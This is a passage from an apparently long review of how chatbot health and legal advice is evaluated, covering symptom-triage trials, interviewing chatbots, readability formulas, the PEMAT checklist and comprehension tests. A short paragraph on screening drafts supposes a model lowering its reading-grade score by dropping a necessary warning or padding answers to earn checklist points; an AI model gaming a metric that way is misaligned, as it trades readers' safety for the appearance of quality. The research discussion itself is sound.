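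Real conversations have at least some of the same problems. Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025), in *What's Up, Doc?*, analysed 11,000 conversations in which people sought health information from chatbots. They found that users sometimes gave incomplete context or asked leading questions that can prompt a chatbot to agree with them. Several of the Oxford participants asked similarly narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?"

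But real use can last much longer than a single session. In *More than Decision Support* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2026), 25 patients kept diaries for four weeks. They used chatbots to negotiate decisions about their care, communicate with clinicians, make sense of medical jargon and get emotional support. Someone who can return to the chatbot the next day, when the pain has moved or a doctor has ruled something out, may supply a detail that was missing at first. A single-session trial would not record that benefit.

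The participants were online volunteers paid £2.25 each, and some of them probably rushed. Carelessness would widen the gap between how well the models did alone and how well their users did. But it is a poor explanation for the difference between those users and the control group, who were recruited from the same website for the same pay. People who do online studies are probably more comfortable with chatbots than the average adult, so the general public might have done worse.

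A more serious problem is that all three models are long out of date. However, when they had the full text, they already named a relevant condition in 95% of cases, so better medical knowledge could have raised that figure by at most five percentage points. To help users name more conditions, newer models would need to ask better questions or give clearer answers, and they may well do both. Better knowledge could have helped more with the choice of care. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether their users would also do better.

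The control group is out of date too. AI summaries in search results were still in limited use when the trial took place. If researchers now told participants to use whatever they normally use at home, many would read AI-written advice.

### Seeing the whole answer can still be no help

An earlier experiment removed the first breakdown. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, showed each of 600 people in Germany one of 27 descriptions that real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care, then chose again after seeing advice about the case. They were randomly assigned to see advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app that asks a series of questions.

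The share of correct choices rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada's advice but was effectively unchanged with ChatGPT's (54.8% to 54.2%). The researchers had entered the symptoms themselves and showed participants only the results, so no participant could leave out a symptom. Even with the entire description, ChatGPT gave advice that did not improve people's decisions.

The before-and-after figures can't show whether ChatGPT's advice was often wrong or people were unable to use it. The researchers had chosen Ada for its accuracy, and it had solved 19 of the 27 cases (70%) in earlier testing, so its users came fairly close to the most they could have gained by following it. In separate interviews with 24 people who used one of the two systems, some complained of generic replies or felt overwhelmed by the amount of information.

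Kopka and colleagues collected these data in March 2024, before the Oxford trial, so the data provide no evidence about newer chatbots. They do suggest that people can benefit from automated symptom advice when it is accurate and they can see what it recommends.

### Chatbots that ask the questions

Doctors don't expect patients to know which symptoms matter, so they ask questions. A chatbot can do the same, but the user has to notice the questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) developed a version of Google's Gemini that asks for missing details, and tested several designs with people who had their own health questions. When the chatbot's questions appeared in the middle or at the end of long answers, only one participant in ten answered them directly. One participant took them for "rhetorical questions to consider".

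The team then put the questions in one column and the current answer in another. In a blinded comparison with 130 people, this version asked a specific question in its first reply in 88% of conversations, compared with 8% for ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash. Participants rated it as more helpful and better tailored to their situation, and conversations about symptoms lasted about five turns instead of three. But they did not clearly prefer either version for next time, and the researchers did not check whether anyone reached a better decision. The two-column layout may also explain some of the improvement.

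*CARE-Bench* includes the same concern in its scoring. In one of its examples, a user reports dizziness without enough detail to choose a level of care, and the right response is to ask for the missing details and briefly explain how to stay safe in the meantime. One answer included this request only at the very end, where a dizzy person could easily miss it.

The best evidence that a chatbot's questions improve its accuracy comes from people with real symptoms. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app to one of five chatbots, all built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One let users lead the conversation, as in an ordinary chat. The other four interviewed users before giving a final list of possible causes. The interviewing chatbots were on average 28% more accurate. A chatbot was counted as accurate if its top five suggestions included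 the diagnosis the user reported from a clinician.

Chatbots were about as accurate when they chose their own questions (72%) as when they asked the standard questions taught to medical students (78%), and chance could explain the difference. The researchers could check accuracy only for the 1,228 participants who reported a diagnosis, and some of those reports may have been wrong. Fewer than 14,000 of the roughly 40,000 people who enrolled completed a conversation, so the sample may also favour people willing to answer a chatbot's questions.

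### Whether the gap has narrowed

The Fitbit results suggest that interviewing reduces the first loss, in which the model never gets the information it needs. They provide little evidence about the second, because Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list and not what users concluded from it. A list of five possible causes also gives people more to choose from than the roughly two that the Oxford participants struggled with.

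There is no known repeat of the full Oxford trial with newer models. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, a review from early 2025, included four studies of language models, none of which let patients enter their own symptoms. By September 2026 there were more studies with real users, but *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that research on chatbots for symptoms and self-care still relied mainly on people's own reports of their use and opinions.

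Several recent studies with patients have the same limitation. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) gave 5,960 US adults either a plain chatbot or one of two that guided them through preparing for a medical appointment. People who used the guided versions were more likely to say they felt prepared and confident about what to ask, and clinicians rated their conversations as more comprehensive. But participants answered the survey immediately after the chat, before they could know how useful the preparation would be.

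In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), a Google chatbot took medical histories from patients before their urgent-care appointments at a US clinic. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), physicians watched every chat and never had to stop one for the preset safety reasons, but they made corrections or additions in up to six chats. The researchers did not compare these patients with any others, and the patients didn't need to decide whether to see a doctor because they had already booked appointments.

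Other studies test newer systems on written cases without any users. *ALLMTS* (2026), which guides a language model through a structured triage procedure, chose the right level of care in 98% of 50 scenarios, compared with 42% for an unguided model and 94.4% for five expert triage nurses. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports much worse results for a product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies, although it recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions. A reply, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), attributes part of that failure to how the cases were posed.

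In the ChatGPT Health test, the odds of a different recommendation in borderline cases rose almost twelvefold when a message mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms, and most of the changes were toward less urgent care. An interview that elicits more information from the user may also elicit such remarks.

Some evidence about what people do after a structured assessment is encouraging. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Xi, 2026) summarises research by Cotte and colleagues on patients' intentions and the care they actually sought. In that research, an AI symptom-assessment platform reduced patients' uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of care. This fits the earlier result for Ada, but both findings concern dedicated symptom checkers, and most people who ask a chatbot about a headache use a general one.

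The Oxford figures show how much the second loss could matter even if the model asked good questions. Suppose better questions raised the share of conversations that mention a relevant condition from 69% to 90%, but users still reported one after only half of those conversations. Then 45% of users would name a relevant condition, well above 34% but still slightly below the estimated 48% for people who mostly used a search engine or the NHS website.

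## Readability formulas and checklists

A readability formula is the quickest way to check whether an answer is easy to read, because a computer can apply it to thousands of answers in seconds. A checklist takes longer because somebody has to read each answer, and that reader is usually an expert rather than someone who needs the advice.

### How the Flesch–Kincaid formula works

J. Peter Kincaid and colleagues devised the most widely used formula for the US Navy in 1975. It estimates the US school grade that a reader must have reached to follow a text:

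grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Suppose a chatbot tells someone with a hacked account: "Change your email password today. Pick one you have not used before. Then sign out on all your other devices." This advice has 20 words, 3 sentences and 27 syllables, or 6.67 words per sentence and 1.35 syllables per word. Its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 2.6 + 15.93 − 15.59 = 2.9, so an eight-year-old should be able to read it.

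"Boot from a live disk and wipe the swap" scores even better. It has nine words of one syllable each, so its grade is 3.51 + 11.8 − 15.59 = −0.3, which is below the first year of school. But most people don't know that a live disk holds a complete operating system, or that the swap is the part of a drive that a computer uses as extra memory. "Telephone your grandmother immediately", which nearly everyone understands, gets a grade of 21.

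Single sentences are a slightly unfair test, because extreme values tend to average out over a longer passage. Even in a long passage, though, the formula ignores word order, so reversing the words in every sentence doesn't change the grade. Deleting the "not" from a warning barely changes it.

Layout also affects the grade. If the password advice appears as three bullet points without full stops, a calculator that ignores line breaks will count one sentence of 20 words and raise the grade from 2.9 to 8.1. Whittaker and Sun (2025), in *Quality and readability of chatbot responses to patient questions*, warn that Flesch Reading Ease scores for the same text can differ by as much as 10 points between calculators. Flesch Reading Ease is a scale from 0 to 100 that combines the same two averages with different weights and gives easier texts higher scores.

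### What the reviews found

Health organisations commonly recommend that material for patients be written at a sixth- to eighth-grade level (ages 11 to 14). Chatbots usually miss this target. *Quantifying Readability in Chatbot-Generated Medical Texts Using Classical Linguistic Indices* (2026) reviewed 140 studies that together applied 14 formulas to text from 21 chatbots. Most of the text was at the level of secondary school or early university. Answers about cancer were among the hardest to read, and two DeepSeek models wrote the easiest text.

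The ranking of chatbots is less reliable than the general finding. The studies asked about different illnesses and often did not report their prompts properly, so a chatbot could look clearer because it was asked easier questions. For these reasons the reviewers did not pool the results statistically, and they did not formally assess the studies' quality.

Whittaker and Sun combined 42 studies containing 86 tests of chatbots. Each study used DISCERN, a questionnaire raters use to judge how fully a text covers 16 points about treatment choices. The answers were rated good or better on DISCERN in 57% of the tests, but were below college reading level in only 12%.

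Readability fell as quality rose, which suggests that fuller answers are harder to read. But quality accounted for only about 6% of the variation in Reading Ease. The relationship was absent among the tests of GPT-4 models, and also when Whittaker and Sun used the Flesch–Kincaid grade instead. The quality scores were also unreliable. In one of the studies, raters' scores for the same answers differed by up to 60 points on a scale from 16 to 80.

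Asking for a lower reading level can make AI answers much easier to read. Whittaker and Sun put six of the studies' questions to GPT-4o, and the answers had an average Reading Ease of 28, a postgraduate level. The average rose to 75 when they asked for a sixth-grade reading level. Most of these answers were at a seventh-grade level, however, and only two of the 12 they collected with two versions of the request reached sixth grade.

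They did not check whether the simpler answers had lost anything important. Other evidence is mixed. One study in their synthesis added "in simple terms" to its prompt, which raised Reading Ease from 39 to 55 but lowered the DISCERN score from 36 to 32. *Readability and information quality in cancer information* (2024) found no significant loss of quality when chatbots rewrote answers at a sixth-grade level. *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials* (Krenn, 2026) reviewed 31 studies that used language models to simplify existing leaflets and web pages. The models often made the content less accurate, and none of the studies tested whether lay readers understood the result.

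### How the PEMAT works

The Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT), from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), covers some of what the formulas leave out. According to AHRQ's *What Is the PEMAT?*, its developers refined the tool over four rounds with untrained raters and also tested it with consumers.

The version for printed material has 24 items. Seventeen concern understandability, including whether the purpose is obvious, whether the text defines medical terms and whether it has informative headings. The other seven concern actionability. Raters give 1 point if they agree with an item and 0 if they disagree, and they can mark some items as not applicable. AHRQ tells them to agree only if the material has the feature at least 80% of the time. Each part has its own score:

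score = points ÷ applicable items × 100

The password advice might score as follows for actionability:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Clearly identifies at least one action | 1 |
| Addresses the reader directly | 1 |
| Breaks actions into manageable, explicit steps | 0 |
| Provides a tool, such as a checklist, wherever one could help | 0 |
| Explains how to do any calculations | Not applicable |
| Explains how to use any charts or tables | Not applicable |
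| Uses visual aids wherever they could make it easier to act | 0 |

It gets no point for explicit steps because it doesn't explain where to find the settings, and none for visual aids because it lacks a screenshot, which would help. The score is 2/5, or 40%.

Adding directions to the right menu would raise the score to 3/5, or 60%. Researchers often treat 70% as the pass mark, so the advice would still fail. But some leave out the items on visual aids because chatbots mostly answer in text, as *Assessing the quality and readability of patient education materials on chemotherapy cardiotoxicity* did. Without those items, the same advice would score 3/4, or 75%, and pass.

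The PEMAT also defines actionability narrowly. It measures whether a text presents actions clearly, but not whether users can carry them out, which only they can report. The impractical advice to change banks, from the *HelpBench* test, could score 100% if it came with clear, illustrated instructions.

### From near zero to 80%

Two studies that used the PEMAT reached very different conclusions about chatbots. *Producing nuclear disaster prevention materials with artificial intelligence chatbots* (Ito, Furukawa and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-3.5, Copilot and Gemini in Japanese. Average actionability ranged from 0% to 6.9%, depending on the chatbot and prompt, although the answers were often easy to understand. When asked to write for sixth-graders, Gemini averaged 84% for understandability and 4% for actionability.

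*Comparative evaluation of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, and Doubao responses to patient questions* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer chatbots on 20 questions about pulmonary contusion, or bruising of the lung. Median actionability was between 58.5% and 80%.

Much of the gap probably comes from the questions. Ito and colleagues used the prompt "Tell me about" followed by search terms such as "Three Mile Island, nuclear power plant, accident". An encyclopedic reply to that is reasonable, and only 11 of the 179 chatbot texts named any action. The web pages that Google returned for the same terms averaged 1.4%, so the chatbots did no worse than a web search. The same research group had earlier found that 49.1% of pamphlets about preparing for a nuclear emergency reached the 70% mark for actionability. Texts on this subject can therefore score high on the checklist when they are meant to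 tell people what to do.

The low scores still reveal a weakness. People in Fukushima Prefecture had used the search terms, including "nuclear power plant, evacuation", in the week after the 2011 disaster began. Many of them presumably wanted to know what to do. A chatbot that receives only keywords can't tell a frightened resident from a student, but it could ask, or it could add a line of safety advice.

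The questions can't fully explain the scores. Only about five of the 20 on lung injuries directly asked what the patient should do, and others were about what causes the injury or why doctors might order a CT scan, yet about three-quarters of ChatGPT's answers scored at least 71%.

Newer models may be more likely to suggest a next step without being asked. Ito and colleagues collected answers in spring 2024, while Xu and colleagues used GPT-5.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Doubao-Seed-2.1 in August 2026. But neither team tested both generations of models, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

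The raters also seem to have applied the checklist differently. In the nuclear study, no chatbot text earned a point for a tool or a visual aid. In the lung study, at least a quarter of ChatGPT's answers scored 100% for actionability, although the researchers had recorded them as plain text. Plain text could score 100% only if the raters decided that a picture would not have helped, or left out the item on visual aids. When five items apply, each is worth 20 percentage points, so a single item can move a score from 60% to 80%.

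Agreement between raters on actionability was only 0.40 in the nuclear study, compared with 0.85 in the lung study, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The nuclear figure is low partly because of the near-zero scores, since this statistic tends to be low when the texts hardly differ. In the lung study, two physicians on the same team read the items in much the same way, after the team had discarded a third physician's ratings for using the wrong scale on another questionnaire, but the nuclear team might not have agreed with them. Differences in rating could plausibly account for 20 to 40 points of the gap, which leaves a large part to the questions and the models. A fairer comparison would put both sets of questions to old and new models and have both teams rate all the answers.

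The lung study also shows how little the formula and the checklist have in common:

| Model | Flesch–Kincaid grade | PEMAT understandability | PEMAT actionability | Answers with a content problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 16.9 | 83.5% | 80% | 9 of 20 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 13.8 | 79% | 80% | 9 of 20 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1 | 14.0 | 73% | 58.5% | 18 of 20 |

GPT-5.6's text scored as the hardest to read on the formula, but the physicians rated it the easiest to understand. They may have given it credit for clear organisation, which the formula doesn't measure, or overlooked words that a patient would struggle with. Neither score reflects accuracy; the last column counts answers with omissions, unsupported claims, errors or outdated advice.

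### Do formulas agree with readers?

In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025) tested eight readability formulas on 60 summaries of scientific papers that people had already rated from 1 to 5 for reading ease. They calculated the correlation between each formula's scores and the average ratings. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relationship.

Flesch–Kincaid scored only 0.16. The best formula, Dale–Chall, scored 0.37, possibly because it takes account of how familiar the words are, although Spache does too and scored only 0.13. These figures are rough because there were so few summaries, and the true value for Flesch–Kincaid could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.4.

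The researchers then asked five language models to rate the same summaries, telling them to use their own judgement and no formula. The correlations ranged from 0.45 to 0.56, so even the weakest model did better than Dale–Chall. These results come from the best of three prompts, so they probably overstate the models' performance a little. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one measure that the other can account for. Flesch–Kincaid accounts for about 3% of the variation in readers' opinions, and the best model for about 31%.

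The disagreements between the formula and the model show how the formula fails on longer passages. A summary written for children about generating electricity from artificial leaves got a Flesch–Kincaid grade of 16.5, probably because of words such as "electricity" and "harvesting". The best language model gave it 4 out of 5 for readability. A medical abstract full of abbreviations such as "GCDC" and "SPE" got grade 10 from the formula and 1 out of 5 from the model. Across ten collections of summaries, Flesch–Kincaid ranked computer science abstracts as the second easiest to read, behind only the collection for children, while the model ranked them last.

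Cachola and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using Flesch–Kincaid for plain-language summaries and combine better formulas with language models, which have their own biases. That seems right for summaries of research in English, but it may not hold for advice. Readers of a science summary don't have to act on it, and may call it easy without noticing a missing step. The ratings also measured perceived understanding, so a model that predicts them well could still fail to predict people's mistakes on a comprehension test.

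### A proposed human-centred score

In *Toward Human-Centered Readability Evaluation*, İlgen and Hattab (2025) propose the Human-Centered Readability Score, a broader measure for health texts. It covers clarity, trustworthiness, tone, cultural relevance and actionability, and combines automatic text analysis with reader ratings. Trustworthiness and tone affect readers' willingness to act, which the PEMAT does not measure.

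The actionability part is a weighted sum:

actionability = λ₁D + λ₂P + λ₃Q + μH

D measures direct commands, P measures step-by-step language, and Q measures details such as when and where to act. A computer calculates all three. H is readers' rating of how able they feel to act, and the other symbols are weights.

The result depends heavily on those weights, which nobody has yet set. Suppose a chatbot gives a person with an abusive partner step-by-step instructions to find and delete the spyware on their phone tonight. The advice might score 0.9 out of 1 on each of the three automatic measures, while people in that situation rate it 0.3 because it could be dangerous. With equal weights, the overall score is 0.75. If readers' ratings have a weight of 0.7 and the other measures 0.1 each, it falls to 0.48.

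Parts of the score may also conflict. Commands raise actionability, but the proposed tone analysis treats softer phrasing as more polite and words such as "must" as possible signs of controlling language. *HelpBench* also deducts points for overly imperative wording. Testing with readers could show how to balance directness and politeness, but İlgen and Hattab have not run a pilot study. They acknowledge that the weights are still conceptual and that collecting all five kinds of rating may be expensive. For now, their proposal is more useful as a list of things to ask readers about than as a score.

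### Screening drafts

Measures based on the text alone are good for finding drafts that need more work. A developer could use a formula to pick out the answers with the longest sentences, or to compare two versions of an answer with the same calculator. A PEMAT rater can notice when an answer about a hacked account never names an action, and a language model can flag unexplained terms. These checks cost much less than recruiting readers, and they let readers spend their time on drafts without obvious faults.

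A poor score is a reason to review a draft, but not always a reason to change it. Cachola and colleagues describe a summary that defined acute respiratory distress syndrome as "a very serious lung disease". Readers rated it 4.05 out of 5, but its Flesch–Kincaid grade was 13.9. Removing the name of the disease would probably improve the grade, but a patient may need that name to understand a doctor's letter.

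A good score is weaker evidence, especially if the developer has trained or prompted the model to achieve it. A model can lower the reading grade level of its answer by splitting sentences or leaving out a necessary warning, and it can earn a PEMAT point by adding a checklist that nobody needs.

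## Testing what readers have understood

A checklist can identify an undefined term, but researchers have to test readers on the text to learn whether the term confused them. The test results often differ from perceived understanding, which is how well readers say they understood.

### From multiple choice to a new case

Multiple-choice tests are quick to mark, but lucky guesses inflate the scores. If everyone who doesn't know an answer picks one at random, then

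share who know = (score − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, used multiple-choice questions to test whether people understood text better after Google's Gemini had simplified it. They randomly assigned 4,563 adults to read short passages on subjects such as medicine, finance and law, either in the original or in Gemini's simplified version. Each question had five options, so random guessing would get 20% right. Readers of the originals got 44.3% right, and readers of the simplified versions got 48.2%. By the formula, about 30% and 35% actually knew the answers. The correction is rough because a plausible wrong option attracts more than its share of guesses.

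Scores also depend on whether readers can look back at the text. They fell by up to nine percentage points when readers couldn't, although people who read the simplified versions still scored higher than those who read the originals. Keeping the text in view suits tests of chatbot advice, which usually stays on the screen, but readers can end up just searching for the right line. The Google team shortened its passages after noticing this in a pilot study. Long chatbot answers would raise the same problem.

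Select-all questions make readers judge every option separately. A question with four options has 15 possible answers if at least one option is right, so a guess rarely earns full marks. These questions can also reveal a false belief alongside a true one. For example, a reader might correctly tick "change your password" but also wrongly tick "delete your email account".

In a recall test, readers write down what they remember after the text is taken away. This shows which instructions they would still remember by the time they reached the pharmacy.

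In teach-back, readers explain the advice in their own words, so that the adviser can correct mistakes and ask again. This can expose misunderstandings that the writer of a multiple-choice test didn't think to include as wrong options. It also requires people to be willing to make an effort. In Guidroz and colleagues' pilot studies, many paid participants wrote free-text answers too short to show whether they had understood.

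A chatbot could run teach-back itself. *DischargeBench* (2026) evaluates chatbots that explain hospital discharge instructions, and its prompt tells them to confirm comprehension after each important point. A chatbot could do that by asking "Does that make sense?", and a confused patient may well say yes. The benchmark also uses simulated patients, so it can check whether the chatbot asks but not whether a real person has understood.

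Spoken teach-back adds the risk of transcription errors. *AI-Augmented Teach-Back in Dentistry* cites word error rates of 10% to 15% for advanced speech recognition in structured clinical conversations. At those rates, a patient's 20-word explanation would contain two or three wrong words. Most of these errors are harmless, but if the software dropped the "not" from "I should not take these with alcohol", a patient who understood the advice would appear to have misunderstood it.

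The most demanding test is to have readers apply the advice to a new case. Suppose people have read the advice to change their email password and sign out on all other devices. A researcher could describe someone who has changed the password but gave an old tablet to a former flatmate, and ask what that person should do next. Readers who can recite the advice may still not realise that it covers a tablet in someone else's home. But a wrong answer is harder to interpret, because it may come from poor general knowledge of computers rather than a problem with the advice.

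### Equal ratings, unequal understanding

In *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) found that readers' ratings of summaries did not match their test scores. They compared human-written summaries of 50 biomedical studies with six GPT-4 versions of each, using prompts that stressed different qualities, such as simplicity or faithfulness to the original. The 150 participants lived in the United States and had no medical training. After reading a summary, they answered three multiple-choice questions about why the researchers did the study, how they did it and what they found. They also rated the summary from 1 to 5 on several qualities and wrote down what they could remember.

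Readers rated the human and AI versions much the same. The one significant difference was that they thought one of the AI versions gave less of the background they needed. Yet they answered significantly more questions correctly after reading the human-written summaries. Guo and colleagues give the average scores only in a chart, so the size of the gap is hard to judge. Readability formulas were misleading, because they rated all the GPT-4 versions as easier to read.

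Recall did not differ significantly, but the researchers scored it by counting the words a participant's account shared with the summary. Someone who repeated a phrase without understanding it would therefore score higher than someone who explained the same point in other words.

The multiple-choice result is also ambiguous. Every version came with the same questions, so readers of a GPT-4 summary could get a question wrong because the wording confused them or because GPT-4 had left out the answer. The omission would still be a fault, but clearer sentences would not fix it.

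Many of the answers were also careless. Only 34% of the 1,346 complete responses passed the researchers' checks on attention and time spent, but the main comparison used all 1,346. People who called themselves experts on a topic got all three questions wrong in half of their responses. Guo and colleagues suggest overconfidence, but random clicking would produce much the same result. Carelessness would be more likely to hide a real difference between the summaries than to create one.

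Readers who rated a summary as simpler were slightly more likely to have understood it. Among the responses that passed the checks, a simplicity rating one standard deviation higher was associated with a score about four percentage points higher. But the ratings did not show that the human-written summaries were easier to understand.

### Summaries shaped by a conversation

A year later, *RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), which Guo also worked on, found that readers understood AI-written summaries better than expert-written ones. Fifty lay readers each read six summaries. Experts at Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, wrote three of them. For the other three, participants first asked a GPT-5.2 chatbot at least three questions about the research, and the model then wrote a summary based on the conversation.

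Readers averaged 9.83 out of 12 on select-all questions about the personalised summaries and 9.03 on those about the expert-written ones. The difference of 0.80 points (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.39) is modest, at nearly seven percentage points, or about 0.38 standard deviations of the individual changes. Twenty-seven people did better with the personalised summaries, 13 did worse and ten did equally well.

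Participants also rated the personalised summaries higher on all nine qualities, by an average of 0.29 points on a five-point scale. The biggest gain, 0.45 points, was for explaining unfamiliar ideas. But participants' ratings had almost no relationship with their test scores, with no correlation stronger than 0.08. So although average ratings and scores both rose, the ratings were no use for identifying who had misunderstood.

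The design allows other explanations for the gain. Everyone read the expert-written summaries first, so some of the gain could come from practice. Chan and colleagues found no steady improvement within either set of three summaries, which makes practice less likely but doesn't rule it out. Length could also have contributed, since the personalised summaries averaged 285 words and the expert-written ones 398. People had also discussed the research with a chatbot before reading the personalised summaries, and that alone might have produced the gain.

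Of 128 eligible people who completed the initial survey, 83 finished the first stage, 68 the second and 50 the third. People who found the material confusing may have been among the first to leave. The 50 who stayed generally had adequate health literacy, and all of them answered a question about risk reduction correctly, so the result may not hold for people who struggle to understand a discharge letter.

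Five people scored at least two points lower with the personalised summaries. They had averaged 11 out of 12 on the expert-written ones, so some decline was likely by chance. Their conversations suggest other causes too. One person asked about a childcare-centre programme that the review found had little or no effect on children's diet or exercise. The chatbot described what such programmes often include, and the participant then chose answers that contradicted the review's findings. Another participant asked only for definitions and later missed questions about the results.

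Chan and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes summaries more effective but less safe. They tested safety on summaries by five models, separate from the ones participants had read. When GPT-5.2 had no information about the reader, the explanations it added scored 64% for support in the medical literature. With personalisation, the score fell to between 49% and 54%. A low score doesn't prove that a statement is false, because the model judge compared each statement with only five short extracts.

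The evidence that personalisation reinforces bias is weaker. The judge found no biased summaries from GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o. The highest rate was 6.5%, for a small open model given the reader's profile as a first-person story. The judge also agreed with most of the human reviewers on only 60% of the summaries they checked for bias.

### What the AI text replaced

The two studies can both be right. Guo and colleagues tested what GPT-4 wrote for a general reader, while Chan and colleagues tested a newer model that could draw on what each reader had asked. To find out which change mattered, researchers could randomly assign people to human-written or AI-written summaries, with or without a chat beforehand.

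Results also depend on what the AI text is compared with. In *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification*, Stephan, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 576 people at a German hospital to read a medical document either in its original form or as simplified by ChatGPT. The originals included scan reports and surgical notes, which doctors write mainly for other doctors. Both ratings and test scores were much higher among people who read the simplified versions.

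| Study | AI-written text | Comparison text | Correct answers, AI-written vs comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | GPT-4 summaries | Human-written plain summaries | Lower |
| Chan and colleagues | GPT-5.2 summaries after a chat | Expert-written plain summaries | 82% vs 75% |
| Stephan and colleagues | Simplified medical documents | Doctors' originals | 82% vs 62% |
| Guidroz and colleagues | Simplified passages | Originals on six subjects | 48% vs 44% |

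The questions differed in difficulty, so only the gap within each row is informative. The gap is widest for documents that weren't written for patients. Guidroz and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since their largest gain, 14.6 percentage points, was on biomedical research papers. Simplification helps less when a skilled writer has already made the text easy to understand.

An evaluation should therefore compare the AI's text with what people would otherwise read. For a patient looking at a scan report online, that is the doctor's original. For someone asking about a common illness, it may be a health service's web page, which is much harder to improve on.

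### Feeling better informed

In *Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations*, Seo, Yook and colleagues (2026) measured only how well people thought they understood what they read. Digital therapeutics are software that treats a health condition. In two experiments in South Korea, 500 people with symptoms of insomnia read about a product for insomnia, and 500 smokers read about one for nicotine dependence. Half of each group read the manufacturer's explanation, and half read a version that GPT-4o had simplified.

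Participants rated how well they understood the product on a scale from 0 to 4, before and after reading. In the insomnia experiment, the average rose from 1.29 to 1.61 with the simplified text and from 1.34 to 1.38 with the manufacturer's original. In the nicotine experiment, it rose from 1.30 to 1.55 with the simplified text and from 1.32 to 1.35 with the original. People felt hardly better informed after reading the original texts, and even with the simplified texts the average stayed below the middle of the scale.

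Seo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test what anyone had learned. They also compared a plain-text original with a simplified version that had bold type and clearer paragraphs, so the layout may account for some of the improvement. Their results are good evidence that people find the new version more approachable, but a smoker could feel better informed and still be wrong about what the product does.

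That possibility is realistic, because people can become more confident without knowing more. In the Google experiment, simplification made readers significantly more confident about the passages on biology and literature. Yet, judging by the overall average, their combined scores on those two subjects did not improve. Guidroz and colleagues conclude that confidence is a poor proxy for comprehension and that researchers should measure both.

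Measuring both understanding and confidence also lets researchers count the people who are confident but wrong. For advice, these people may matter more than the average score. Unlike people who know they are confused, they have no reason to ask the chatbot again or call a helpline.

### Court rulings and contracts

An early test of legal texts, from July 2023, used US Supreme Court rulings. In *Translating Legalese*, Ash, Kesari and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 summarise 15 well-known cases for a seventh-grade reader, aged about 12. They recruited 120 people, half of them with a college degree. Each person read summaries of about five cases. For each case, they were randomly given either GPT-4's summary or one by legal professionals from the website Justia.

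Only two questions tested comprehension. One asked which area of law the case concerned, and 96% of answers were correct, so the question was too easy to show a difference between the summaries. The other asked which way the court had ruled, such as for or against abortion rights. Readers got this right about 80% of the time with GPT-4's summaries and roughly 69% with Justia's. A guess between two options is right half the time, so the formula that corrects for guessing puts the shares of readers who knew the answer at about 60% and 38%. Some of them may have known the ruling from the news.

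This was a substantial improvement, but the Justia summaries used for comparison were hard to read, scoring at about the level of a university graduate on a readability formula. The prompt also told GPT-4 to persuade readers to agree with the court, which may have made the outcome easier to identify.

Readers, especially those without a college degree, preferred the AI summaries. Ash and colleagues infer that such summaries "bridge the gap in comprehension" for people with less education. However, they compared education groups on ratings of clarity and usefulness, not on readers' answers about the rulings.

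Knowing who won a famous case also doesn't show that a reader would know what to do about an eviction notice. Guidroz and colleagues came closer to everyday needs with five legal texts on matters such as housing and contracts. After simplification, scores on these texts rose by 3.5 percentage points, and readers' confidence rose too. That is a small gain for someone about to sign a lease, although a tenant with money at stake would probably read more carefully than the participants, who had no lease to sign.

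### What simplification drops

Lawyers care about exceptions, and simplification can easily remove them. One of Ash and colleagues' cases concerned a Mississippi law that banned abortions after 15 weeks except in medical emergencies or for severe fetal abnormality. In its seventh-grade summary, GPT-4 wrote that the law banned "most abortions after 15 weeks" and mentioned neither exception. A reader of that summary could correctly identify the winning side without learning what the law allowed in an emergency.

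Simplification can also add mistakes. Below its summary of a 2007 abortion case, GPT-4 defined four legal terms that were in the prompt as examples of jargon but not in the summary. It defined "penumbras" as shadows seen during an eclipse, but in US constitutional law they are rights implied by other rights. A trained legal professional had read all the summaries and was satisfied with their quality, and neither test question would have revealed the error.

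Even when a text keeps a detail, readers may skip it. In *Know Your Audience*, August, Lo and colleagues (2024) ran three experiments, each with about 200 people, on summaries of scientific papers at three levels of complexity. The simplest summaries generally worked best for people who knew little about the topic. But people who knew more were more likely to skip parts of the simple versions, most often the study's limitations. This happened even in the third experiment, where the simple summaries were meant to explain details instead of removing them.

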